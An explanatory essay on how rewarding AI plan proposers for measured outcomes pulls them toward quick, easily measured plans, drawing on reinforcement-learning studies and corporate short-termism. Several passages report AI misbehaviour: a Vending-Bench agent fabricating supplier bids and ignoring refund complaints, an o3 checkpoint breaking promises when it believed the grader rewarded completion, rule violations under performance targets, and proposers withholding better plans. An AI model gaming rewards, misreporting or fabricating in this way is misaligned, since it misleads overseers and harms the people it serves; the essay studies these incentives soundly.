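# Outcome-based rewards and the pull toward AI plans with quick, easily measured results

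## Paying AI systems for the results of the plans they propose

An outcome reward is a score, rarely money, that an AI system receives for what happened after someone carried out its plan. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When the score comes from measured results, plans that produce early benefits on a clear metric have an advantage over plans whose benefits arrive slowly or are spread thinly across many people. Firms face the same problem when they base managers' pay on this year's figures.

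The difficulty most directly affects designs that separate planning from acting. In these designs, a *proposer* is an AI system that suggests plans but neither chooses among them nor carries them out. The *principal* is the person or body, such as a city government or a company's board, on whose behalf others propose, choose and carry out plans.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler described a design of this kind, which he called an "open agency". He contrasted it with an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent has its own goals, forms plans internally and acts on them. In an open agency, people state a goal in a prompt, and several generative models (systems that, like today's chatbots, produce varied outputs on request) propose a range of plans. Critics compare the plans and help people select one and discard most of the others. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in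 small steps, under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors track the results so that the plan can be revised. Drexler had large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organizations already separate planning, management and auditing.

Drexler warned against reading these jobs as separate machines. They are roles, and one very capable model could fill any of them, so a proposer need not be simple or weak. His follow-up, *Role Architectures*, leaves the final choice to humans, with AI helping to evaluate and explain the options. It also notes that proposing a long-term plan can itself be a short task. For example, a model can finish its job of writing a twenty-year plan for a water system in a few minutes.

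What the model leaves open is how to make proposers good at their job. *Role Architectures* mentions prompts, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. Someone still has to decide what counts as a good proposal for the purposes of training. It could be a proposal that the principal picks, or it could be one that turns out well. (A principal could also grade the reasoning in a proposal without waiting for results, which researchers call process-based supervision.)

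### Rewarding selection or rewarding results

Under a selection reward, the proposer earns a reward when the principal picks its plan. This reward is immediate and easy to administer. Unlike an outcome reward, it works the same way whether the plan's effects come next week or in twenty years.

The weakness of rewarding an AI system when its plan is selected is that people pick what looks good to them. *Role Architectures* concedes that a mild form of this problem arises even without deliberate training, because people keep and copy the systems whose output appeals to them, which favors appealing systems "even without intent or planning". *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) models an expert who cares which decision the principal makes, and concludes that such an expert has a clear incentive to misreport unless a payment rule offsets it. A selection reward gives the proposer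 an interest in the decision that it did not have before, because its whole score now depends on which plan is chosen.

How much this matters depends on how well AI systems persuade, and they persuade very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with the strongest human persuaders the researchers could find. They held a tournament in which 1,154 British crowd workers competed across 9,475 conversations, brought in coached elite debaters, and paid cash bonuses that rose with a person's effectiveness relative to the AI. The AI was still more persuasive. The conversations were about people's attitudes rather than spending plans, but an official reading a proposal would probably not be much harder to persuade.

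*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing the two rewards. The researchers trained one shopping chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of a conversation, and another on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. Then 200 real people used the chatbots to look for products that had to meet a stated requirement, such as an 8K screen. Their initial ratings were similar, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The researchers also scored each person's result as −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that met it. The average score was −0.16 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43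 for the other, and the regret rates were 64 percent and 23 percent.

That is good evidence that approval before the results and approval after them can train very different advisers. It is also about as favorable a case for rewarding results as possible, because a wrong screen resolution shows up when the customer opens the box, and its cause is obvious.

Another argument for rewarding results is that human judgement can limit how good a proposer gets. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert grades an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters underestimate. They propose basing rewards on measurements of the world, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor, or carbon dioxide levels for a climate project. They also want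 agents to pursue goals over years and accept short-term losses, and they suggest that user feedback could correct a badly chosen reward. A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of their forecast but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. Paying proposers for results also raises a narrower worry. Heart rate, sleep and exam marks can all be measured fairly soon, so rewarding them could favour plans that produce quick results.

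The clearest argument for outcome rewards is mathematical. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who asks an expert for a recommendation, follows it, and pays the expert according to the outcome. Suppose the expert receives a fixed positive share of what the outcome is worth to the principal. The expert's expected pay is then proportional to the principal's expected value, so the action that is best for the principal is also best for the expert. They also prove a converse: leaving aside degenerate cases, every payment rule that gives the expert no reason to recommend a worse action amounts to giving or selling the expert such a share. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues also found that, for a broad class of preferences, a principal can get a single expert to name the action the principal prefers.

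An alternative is to pay the expert for accurate forecasts, but this can favor plans with easily predicted results over better plans. Oesterheld and Conitzer apply a standard accuracy score to the expert's forecast for the recommended action. Suppose the best action leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action leads to one poor outcome for certain. An honest forecast earns an expected score of 1/10 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. The principal could instead ask experts to forecast every available action and then choose among them. Chen and colleagues show that guaranteeing strict honesty in this case requires the principal to choose at random, giving every action some chance of being taken. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids this requirement by making two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, although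 one of its decision rules becomes random choice when the forecasts contain even slight errors.

So paying AI systems a share of the results has a theoretical foundation, but the proof requires two conditions that an open agency may not meet. First, the principal must always follow the recommendation. In an open agency, the principal chooses among rival plans, and a plan that nobody executes earns nothing, so a proposer's expected reward is the probability that its plan is selected multiplied by the plan's expected score after execution. Persuasion therefore still increases the expected reward, but by less for plans that will score badly. Second, the principal must be able to observe *u*, everything the outcome is worth, whereas a city government can observe only a set of databases.

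### True value, metrics and distortion

A plan's *true value* is everything it brings about that the principal cares about, whether or not anyone measures it. The *metric* is the quantity someone records and uses to compute the reward. The *measurement window* is the period after execution in which results count toward the reward. *Distortion* is the difference between the plans a reward favors and the plans the principal would choose if they knew all the effects.

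A metric distorts the choice between plans when it ranks them differently than their true values would. This can happen when it captures most of one plan's value but little of another's, a situation economists analyze with the multitask model. A metric that recorded half of every plan's true value would understate them all but keep their order, so it would not distort the choice.

In a hypothetical example, a city compares three plans of equal cost, with value measured in arbitrary units. Plan A sends text reminders for clinic appointments and is worth 10, all in year one. Plan B replaces lead pipes and is worth 2 a year for 20 years. Plan C makes the air slightly cleaner and is worth 25 in year one, spread over a million residents. The city scores proposers on clinic data from the first year, which capture the benefit of the reminders but almost none of the benefit of the other two plans.

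| Plan | True value | Value in year one | One-year clinic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: appointment reminders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: lead pipe replacement | 40 | 2 | close to 0 |
| C: slightly cleaner air | 25 | 25 | close to 0 |

The principal ranks the plans B, C, A, but the score ranks A first. If the city ends up with A, it gives up 30 units of true value compared with B. Plan B loses because most of its value arrives after the one-year window. Even a perfect metric with that window would rank B last, with 2 units against 25 for C and 10 for A. C would come first under that metric, but it loses under the actual score because its benefit is spread so widely that each resident gains only 0.000025 units, which no clinic record will show.

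A reward that favors quick results distorts the ranking of plans only if it departs from the principal's own ranking, and the principal may also prefer benefits sooner. The ranking above assumes a city that values year twenty the same as year one. Economists express impatience as a discount rate, and Liang and colleagues similarly define a user's utility with a discount factor that multiplies later rewards. If the city discounts at 6 percent a year, plan B is worth about 24.3 in year-one terms and falls just behind plan C, so a reward that put C ahead of B would match the city's preferences. But plan A would catch up with plan B only at a discount rate of about 25 percent, and no discount rate puts A ahead of C, since both deliver their benefits in the same year.

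People make the final choice in an open agency, but this protects the principal from a bad plan only if someone has also proposed a better one. A proposer that could draft either plan expects a reward of 10 if the city carries out the reminder plan and almost nothing if it carries out the pipe plan. It therefore does better by leaving out the pipe plan, and the city then can't choose it.

### How a proposer comes to favor measurable plans

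In the simplest case, rewards can change which plans an AI proposer produces without any scheming on its part, because training reinforces whatever scored well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a system that influence its actions. Patterns behind high-scoring behavior gain influence, and the rest lose it. A pattern can be as simple as a habit of closing brackets in code. If the city's proposers draft thousands of plans in training and the ones involving clinics keep scoring well, clinic plans become more frequent. No proposer has to know that a score exists, remember its last proposal, or want anything beyond the task at hand, so keeping tasks short, as *Role Architectures* recommends, does not prevent this. However, training cannot reinforce a plan that no proposer ever tries,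 and *The behavioral selection model* predicts that habits from earlier training will persist alongside whatever the reward selects.

Telling the system to maximize a score is a more direct route. Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives an AI agent a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the headline score in the current version is the money balance on the last day. The score therefore depends almost entirely on one metric at one date, and customer goodwill after that date adds nothing to it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive run, while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

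*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 40 workplace tasks in which reaching a performance figure conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. One version of the prompt ordered the agent to reach the figure, and the other only said that a good figure mattered. Violation rates ran from 0 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. The order raised the rate for eight models and lowered it for three, often by only a few points, which could easily be noise with about 40 runs in each version. The benchmark measures rule-breaking by agents carrying out tasks, whereas an AI that drifts toward proposing clinic plans breaks no rule. Still, mentioning the metric in a prompt seems to have much of the effect of an explicit order.

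A system can also work out how it will be scored and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from behavior that merely happens to score well. The two are hard to tell apart because they look identical whenever the grader (the automated process that assigns scores) rewards what the developers intended. To separate them, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and others a grader that rewards honesty, and in each case the developer's leadership held the opposite preference. The copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87 percent of the time when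 it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The model had become more sensitive to the grader during training, although nobody had designed the training to have that effect.

Those are coding models, and that work includes no comparable experiment on AI systems that propose long-term plans, but the worry applies to them fairly directly. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the main near-term risk from such systems is that they try to perform well only "in ways that can be checked", and a plan whose benefits take twenty years to appear is very hard to check.

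The three routes lead to different behavior when the metric changes. Suppose the city announces that next year's score will use lead levels in tap water. A proposer with reinforced habits keeps suggesting reminders until further training weakens the habit. One that follows an instruction switches when somebody rewrites the instruction. A proposer that reasons about its grader switches as soon as it believes the announcement, but keeps proposing reminders if it suspects that the city will still look at clinic data.

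## How the date of measurement favors quick plans

To isolate the effect of timing, suppose the city replaces its clinic score with a perfect metric that records all of a plan's value in the year it arrives. Plan A, the appointment reminders worth 10 in year one, can still beat plan B, the lead pipe replacement worth 2 a year for 20 years, for at least six reasons. A longer measurement window fixes some of these problems and makes others worse.

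### Benefits that arrive after the cut-off

If the reward is the sum of measured benefits over a fixed window, plan A scores 10 whatever the window's length, and plan B scores 2 per year for up to 20 years. B has 2 after one year, ties with A at five years and leads from year six. A six-year window is therefore long enough to rank the plans correctly, even though it counts only 12 of the 40 units that B's pipes eventually provide. But the right length is hard to choose beforehand because it depends on the plans being compared. Against a quick plan worth 30, B would need 16 years to pull ahead.

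Developers of language models have run something close to this experiment, with answer length in place of years. Models that reason before answering produce thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers cap the number during training. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a cap of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off some 40 percent of a math model's answers. Those answers scored zero, even if they would have been right when finished. The expected reward is the probability of finishing within the cap multiplied by the accuracy of finished answers, and training can raise either one. Over the first 100 steps, the share of cut-off answers fell sharply, while accuracy among finished answers dropped. Even in tests that allowed 32,000 tokens, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400.

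So a cut-off can make a system quicker before it makes it better. The harm in this case was small. Accuracy held up when the model had more room, and answers grew longer and better again once the developers raised the cap. Some developers even want shorter answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method called ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward beyond a cap and keeps tightening the cap so that the model learns to reason more briefly. A math answer can often be shortened without getting worse, but a plan that provides cleaner water over twenty years can't provide the same benefit in one, so a proposer under the same pressure would have to switch to a different plan.

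Agents trained under a short step limit can keep stopping early after the limit is raised. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents to carry out tasks on websites within a fixed number of steps. Agents limited to five steps learned fast but got worse with further training. In tests that allowed many more steps, they often stopped too early.

A cut-off can also hide the difference between good and bad slow plans. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that capped attempts at 256 tokens. Every attempt was cut off and failed alike, so the training procedure had nothing to learn from. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3 percent ran over, and the reward climbed to 2.96 out of roughly 3. A city that scores twenty-year plans after one year, when their benefit is due in year twenty, has the same problem as the first run. Its proposers would learn to avoid such plans without learning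 which ones are good.

### Discounting

A discounted reward multiplies each year's benefit by a factor γ (gamma) once for every year of waiting. If b₁ is the benefit in year one, b₂ the benefit in year two and so on, the reward is

V = b₁ + γb₂ + γ²b₃ + …

Plan B's discounted score over the full 20 years is 2(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, B scores about 17.6 and beats plan A, which scores 10. If γ is 0.8, B scores about 9.9 and narrowly loses. The table shows B's score when the city combines discounting with a cut-off. A still scores 10 in every case.

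| Years measured | B, no discounting | B, yearly factor 0.9 | B, yearly factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.0 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 40 | 17.6 | 9.9 |

A longer window helps in the 0.9 column, where B overtakes A in year seven. In the 0.8 column no window is long enough, because even if the pipes delivered 2 units a year forever, their discounted value would approach but never exceed 10.

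The size of the discount factor matters less than the length of the time step it applies to. In reinforcement learning, a factor of 0.99 reduces the value of a delayed benefit by only 1 percent per step, but if each step is a day, a benefit one year away counts for about 2.5 percent of its value.

Engineers often choose the discount factor to make learning manageable, regardless of anyone's preferences about time. According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), raising the factor can make errors build up in the system's estimates of future reward, but lowering it is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are rare. Language-model training often avoids the issue. For example, *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with long tasks for language-model agents, sets the factor to 1 and gives a single reward at the end.

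Discounting is probably the easiest of the six causes to remove from an open agency. A proposer's task ends when it has written the plan, so the following twenty years are not steps in that task. Results from those years are discounted only if whoever computes the reward chooses to discount them, and this causes no distortion if the discount rate matches the city's own.

### Pending results recorded as failures

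A cut-off leaves out benefits that arrive after it. A different error occurs when a training procedure uses a result that is not yet final, which statisticians call censored, and records a benefit that has not appeared yet as no benefit.

Online advertisers have for years had to measure success before all the sales have happened, because people often click on an advertisement and buy later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), by Olivier Chapelle, reports that a sale can come up to a month after the click. A click that hasn't led to a sale may therefore still lead to one, or may never do so. If a share p of clicks eventually leads to a sale, and a share F of those sales happens before someone checks, the recorded success rate is p × F.

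The same arithmetic can make the less successful of two kinds of plan look better. Suppose one kind succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the city can confirm every success within a year. The other succeeds 80 percent of the time, but the city can confirm only a quarter of its successes within a year. After one year, the city has recorded success rates of 60 percent and 20 percent. Dividing the second rate by 0.25, the share of successes confirmed by then, gives the true rate of 80 percent.

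Real corrections are more elaborate versions of that division. Chapelle's method fits one model of whether a customer will buy and another of how long buyers take. It counts a customer who still hasn't bought after the expected delay as a failure, and one who clicked an hour ago as too early to tell. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, instead give some records more weight to make up for the missing sales. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, and their method beat the existing one both on stored data and in live advertising.

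Waiting until all the results are in can make a model less useful, because it learns from older data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, tested this with data from the shopping site Taobao, where purchases count for seven days after a click. About 40 percent of the final sales value came immediately and a little over 60 percent within a day. A model that learned from each purchase as it happened tended to underestimate totals, but it ranked customers better than a model that waited the full week, scoring 0.8165 against 0.8055 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then improved accuracy by a further 2.19 percent with a system that, among other things, scaled up partial totals to predict final ones.

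Leaving pending results out of the training data creates a new problem, even though it sounds safer than counting them as failures. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on programming problems and tried ignoring all answers that ran past the length limit. The scores of finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished ones climbed toward 100 percent and the overall reward stayed low. Training now maximized reward only among finished answers, so the model was not penalized for failing to finish. The Skywork developers saw the same pattern and called it a form of reward hacking. A city would create the same problem if it scored proposers on the average of all plans with reported results. A proposer could then raise its score by submitting plans whose failures nobody ever reports.

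Another approach is to count pending results as successes until the actual results arrive. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, analyzes this for "bandit" problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the result only for the option it picked. Suppose a city has carried out ten plans of one kind, four have results, and one of those four succeeded. Treating pending plans as failures gives an estimated success rate of 0.1, ignoring them gives 0.25, and Han's approach gives 0.7 plus a margin for uncertainty. The estimate falls if failures come in. This protects slow options from early dismissal, and Han proves limits on how much the learner can lose by using this approach. But it can also favor slow options too much. Han constructs a case in which a worse option's results arrive so late that the pending ones keep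 its estimate high, and the learner goes on choosing it.

The worst cases occur when the delay depends on the result itself. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, note that if failures arrive sooner than successes, the observed average is too low. The bias can be upward for one option and downward for another, so the best option can look worse than its rivals. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) likewise finds that delays that differ between options are manageable, while delays that depend on the result make the problem fundamentally harder. When some results never arrive, even unlimited data may not help. Han describes two situations that no method can tell apart because they produce identical records. In one, the unreported results of the first option were successes, and in the other, those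 of the second option were.

A longer window fixes censoring only if the city waits for it to close before using the results. If training continues in the meantime, a longer window leaves more results pending. Some evidence suggests that a high enough token limit solves the problem for language models. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared penalizing cut-off answers with ignoring them. Ignoring them clearly helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, penalizing them worked better. The statistical corrections are harder to apply to the city's plans. Advertisers know how late sales usually come because they have tracked millions of earlier clicks to the end. A city planning a new kind of twenty-year program has no such history, so nobody yet knows the value of F to divide by.

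### Quick plans return more rewards

Cut-offs, discounting and censoring all lower the score of a slow plan, but even when every score is correct, quick plans can gain an advantage because their rewards arrive more often. If one city department runs one-year plans back to back and another runs a single twenty-year plan, the first returns twenty rewards in the time the second returns one. Training therefore has twenty chances to improve the proposer's one-year plans. As those plans improve, they win more often, and the proposer drafts more of them and fewer slow ones. This effect arises only through training, since a proposer that reasons about its score and expects 40 for the pipes has no reason to prefer reminders.

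A single pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that on the longest tasks AI systems could then do, a model might generate a million tokens to get that one bit. The essay quotes the writer Steve Newman, who considers "one bit of learning per month" far too little for training models to run long projects alone. It adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that grading partial success can raise them. Plan B could be measured every year, but a flood barrier whose value shows only in the next great storm could not.

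Running plans in parallel helps, but only after the first twenty-year plan finishes. If the city starts one plan of each kind every year, it learns only from one-year plans for the first 19 years. From year 20 on, it receives one result of each kind per year. By year 40 it has 40 results from one-year plans and 21 from twenty-year plans, which is not a severe imbalance.

AI developers face a small version of this startup problem. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that when a model works on many tasks at once, the short ones finish first, so training on results in order of arrival would start with a sample skewed toward short tasks. The model's developers therefore produce a stock of results before training begins, sort them by length and draw each batch from the whole range. *DORA* (2026) criticizes the common shortcut of starting more attempts than needed and dropping those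 still running once enough have finished, because it discards the long chains of reasoning that matter most. Building a stock of finished runs delays a developer only slightly, whereas building a stock of results for lead pipes takes twenty years.

Giving a reward only at the end of a plan may not slow learning much. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) mathematically analyzes an agent that makes a series of movements toward a target and earns most of its reward for where it ends up. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent had to find the target, but did not grow with the number of steps before the reward. Late reward only added a shorter second phase, in which an agent that could already reach the target learned to take a straighter path. This suggests that a twenty-step plan need not require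 more results than a one-step plan. However, the model measures learning time in training updates, which leaves out how long each result takes to arrive, and it assumes enough episodes for chance to average out.

Other work finds that length does hurt when every step must succeed. A plan with twenty steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time has only a 12 percent chance of success. *h1* (2025) studies a simplified model of such tasks, in which training directly on long tasks produces almost no signal because so few attempts earn a reward. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them reduces the number of attempts needed, and the reduction grows exponentially with task length.

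An alternative is to train on a very large number of attempts. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that a reward for the final outcome alone can be enough for long interactive tasks, and its main training run succeeded with attempts that averaged 42.5 turns. That run used 259,200 attempts, which is feasible in simulated apps, but a city can't replace its pipes even a hundred times to test a plan.

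A longer window removes the advantage of quick plans, but it does so by delaying feedback on them. If the city pays every reward after twenty years, proposers get results on reminders no more often than on pipes, and they learn slowly about both.

### Later results contain more unrelated events

Many things besides a city's plan affect its residents' health over twenty years, such as a new factory, an unusually bad flu season, or families moving in and out. If these events are as likely to help as to hurt, they don't change a plan's average reward. But they make each reward a less reliable measure of the plan's effect, so training requires more rewards.

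Whether a longer window helps depends on how long the disturbances last. Suppose unrelated events add a random error with a standard deviation of 4 to each year's measurement. After one year, plan B's benefit is 2, half the typical error. If the errors are independent from year to year, then over twenty years B's benefit adds up to 40, while the typical error grows only to about 18 because good and bad years partly cancel. The longer window makes B easier to judge but A harder, because A's benefit is still 10 units while the typical error has grown from 4 to about 18.

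But some disturbances, such as a new factory, last beyond the year in which they begin. If every disturbance persists, the errors accumulate, and the typical error over twenty years is about 214, more than five times B's total benefit. The city would then need about 115 pipe programs for the average result to be two standard errors above zero, compared with 16 with a one-year window. Comparing the city with a similar one that had the same shocks would remove part of the error.

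Even in a simulation with no outside events, it is hard to work out which actions led to a late reward, because the system has taken many by then. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, treats it as a central technical problem of the field because a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

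*MAGIC* (2026) gives perhaps the cleanest measurement. The researchers delayed the rewards in a game that several AI agents play as a team. With a standard training method, the agents won 54.8 percent of games without extra delay, 52.4 percent with a delay of two steps, 35.5 percent with four, 24.1 percent with six and 12.4 percent with twelve. The researchers' own method, which uses a learned model of the game to look ahead, won 71.5 percent at a delay of six. At a delay of twelve its best result was 39.5 percent, and looking more than eight steps ahead made results worse because errors in the learned model accumulated.

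The web agents in *Thinking vs. Doing* had a related problem. An agent that succeeded after wandering around a website received credit for the wandering too, and early in training the agents with a twenty-step limit came to favor going back and trying random links. On a benchmark of 427 tasks, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps lowered the success rate from the untrained model's 55.8 percent to 45.2 percent. A fixed limit of 10 raised it to 59.1 percent, and a limit that rose gradually from 10 to 30 raised it to 64.8 percent. So the longer window helped only when the agent reached it in stages. It is less clear that stages would help an AI that proposes plans, since practice with quick plans such as appointment reminders teaches little about slower ones such as work on pipes.

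Noise favors quick plans indirectly, by giving developers a reason to favor them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this has already happened with chatbots that give personal advice. Effects on a person's well-being appear late and are hard to observe, so developers train on approval and engagement, which are plentiful. The paper describes optimization as drifting toward whatever signal is dense and available. It makes an argument and reports no experiment, but the incentive it describes would apply equally to a city that had weekly data on clinic visits but data on lead-related illness only once a decade.

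### The model is gone before its results arrive

AI companies replace models much sooner than cities replace pipes. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by October the Oxford essay described it as "quietly retired". If a proposer stays in training for one year, it can earn 10 from plan A and 2 from plan B, whatever window the city has announced.

Uncertainty about when a model will be retired has the same effect as discounting later rewards. Suppose a model in training has an 80 percent chance each year of still being in training the next year. The reward it can expect to receive from plan B is again the discounted sum, with a factor of 0.8, or about 9.9. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected reward is 4. This happens even if the city values year twenty as much as year one and nobody has chosen to discount anything. A longer measurement window can't fix this, because the later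 rewards arrive after the model has stopped learning.

The city could use the late results to train a successor. But reinforcement learning works best on a model's own recent behavior, and results from older versions can push the model in the wrong direction. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes experiments that use a result only if the version that produced it is at most a set number of updates behind. The Solar developers discard a run when too much of it comes from outdated versions. They also compare how likely the old and new versions were to write each token, and exclude tokens where the two likelihoods differ too much. These rules cover gaps of a few updates within one training run, but a plan from twenty years ago would come from a different model.

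Conditions also change while the results are pending. *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (2022) tested a simple learner with delayed rewards. In a stable simulation, the delay slowed the learner at first, but after about 10,000 steps its average reward was not significantly different from that of a learner without delay. In another simulation, changing seasons significantly affected the total reward. A lesson about how to reach patients by text message may be out of date within five years, while a lesson about pipes will probably stay useful for longer.

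A successor can also read the old records as ordinary information, which avoids the technical problem of training on another model's behavior. It would then know that pipe programs had delivered 40 units and reminders 10. This knowledge would help a proposer whose reward already favored good long-term plans, but a proposer whose reward still counted only the first year's results could continue to suggest reminders.

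## Evidence from managers and companies rewarded for early results

For decades, companies have paid managers for early results, and economists have studied what happens to slower investments. They call the suspected problem short-termism, giving up a larger later benefit for a smaller early one. The timing of rewards seems to change what managers and companies invest in. The clearest case is cancer research, where drug companies mostly test treatments whose effects show up quickly. It is much less clear that short-termism has damaged the economy as a whole.

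### Why managers inflate profits when investors expect it

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a mathematical model in which a manager raises this year's profit at the expense of later ones even though investors expect it. This addresses the common objection that investors would notice and mark the shares down, so a manager who wants a high share price should not cut good investments.

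In the model, part of a company's profit lasts and part is luck. Nobody can see the two parts separately, so investors use this year's profit to forecast future profits. The manager can raise this year's profit by secretly borrowing from next year's, for example by cutting customer service, which saves money now and loses customers later. The first dollar borrowed costs the company 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager gives up the least valuable projects first. The company is therefore worth most if the manager borrows nothing.

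But the manager sells a fraction π of their shares at the current price. Suppose an extra dollar of profit today raises investors' forecast for every later year by α dollars. The value of the shares then rises by α/r, and the manager collects that gain on the shares sold. The manager also escapes next year's loss on those shares, because the buyers bear it. The manager keeps borrowing until the last dollar costs the company C dollars next year, where

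C = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

If the required return is 10 percent, the manager sells a tenth of the shares and α is 0.2, then C is about 1.47. The manager will give up as much as $1.47 next year to report one more dollar today, though shareholders would want to give up at most $1.10. The manager therefore drops any hidden investment that returns less than 47 percent, whereas a manager who never sold shares would drop only those returning less than 10 percent.

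Investors in the model know this, so they estimate how much a manager in that position would borrow and subtract it from the reported profit, which makes the share price right. But they can't see how much any particular manager has borrowed. If one manager stopped borrowing, the reported profit would fall, investors would still subtract the usual amount, and the shares would sell for too little. Shareholders would be better off if managers never borrowed and investors never expected them to, but once investors stopped expecting it, each manager would gain by borrowing again.

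The model depends on the borrowing being hidden. Anyone can see whether a company has built a factory, but it is hard to distinguish spending on customer loyalty from ordinary running costs. Stein therefore expected managers to avoid cutting the investments that accounts record most clearly, so studies of company accounts could miss much of the problem.

The pressure also grows with α. If α were 0.5 in the example above, the manager would drop any hidden investment that returned less than 83 percent. At a young biotechnology company whose future depends on a drug that doesn't exist yet, current profit predicts very little, so α is small. High share prices for loss-making start-ups are therefore weak evidence that managers of older companies are free to invest for the long term.

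Stein's example from a real company is suggestive at best. Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, invested in small technology firms and left their losses out of its reported profit until an accounting change in 1985. Its yearly investment in these firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. But its spending on internal research kept growing quickly, even though that also reduced reported profit.

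### Chief executives who are about to sell shares

Many executives admit to sacrificing long-term value for short-term results. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78 percent would give up some economic value for smoother profits, and 55 percent would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing analysts' average profit forecast for the quarter. Most of those who made such sacrifices thought them the lesser evil because the market reacts so severely to a missed forecast. The published version (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports that managers would rather make business decisions that might hurt the company later than make accounting adjustments that the rules allow.

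Only about 10 percent of the executives approached took part, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. It is also hard to learn much by simply comparing executives who sell shares with those who don't, because a chief executive who hears bad news about the company might respond by selling shares and canceling projects, even if neither decision affected the other.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) examines what happens when executives' shares and stock options "vest", meaning that the executive becomes free to sell or use them. Boards usually set vesting dates several years ahead, so the amount vesting in a given quarter probably has little to do with that quarter's investment opportunities. Across 26,724 quarters of data from US companies, when the value vesting was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold $140,000 more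 in shares on average, and spending on research and equipment grew more slowly. The slowdown, at an annual rate, was 0.2 percent of the company's assets, or 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. For a company of median size, that is about $1.8 million a year.

The result held when the researchers counted only shares and options awarded at least two years earlier. Few boards can forecast a particular quarter that far ahead, so they are unlikely to have produced the result by scheduling vesting for periods when they expected few good projects. The pressure might have done some good if the executives had been investing too much. The researchers found no improvement in costs or sales growth, which suggests that the cuts weren't part of a general drive for efficiency. But they could observe only how much a company invested, not whether the canceled projects were any good.

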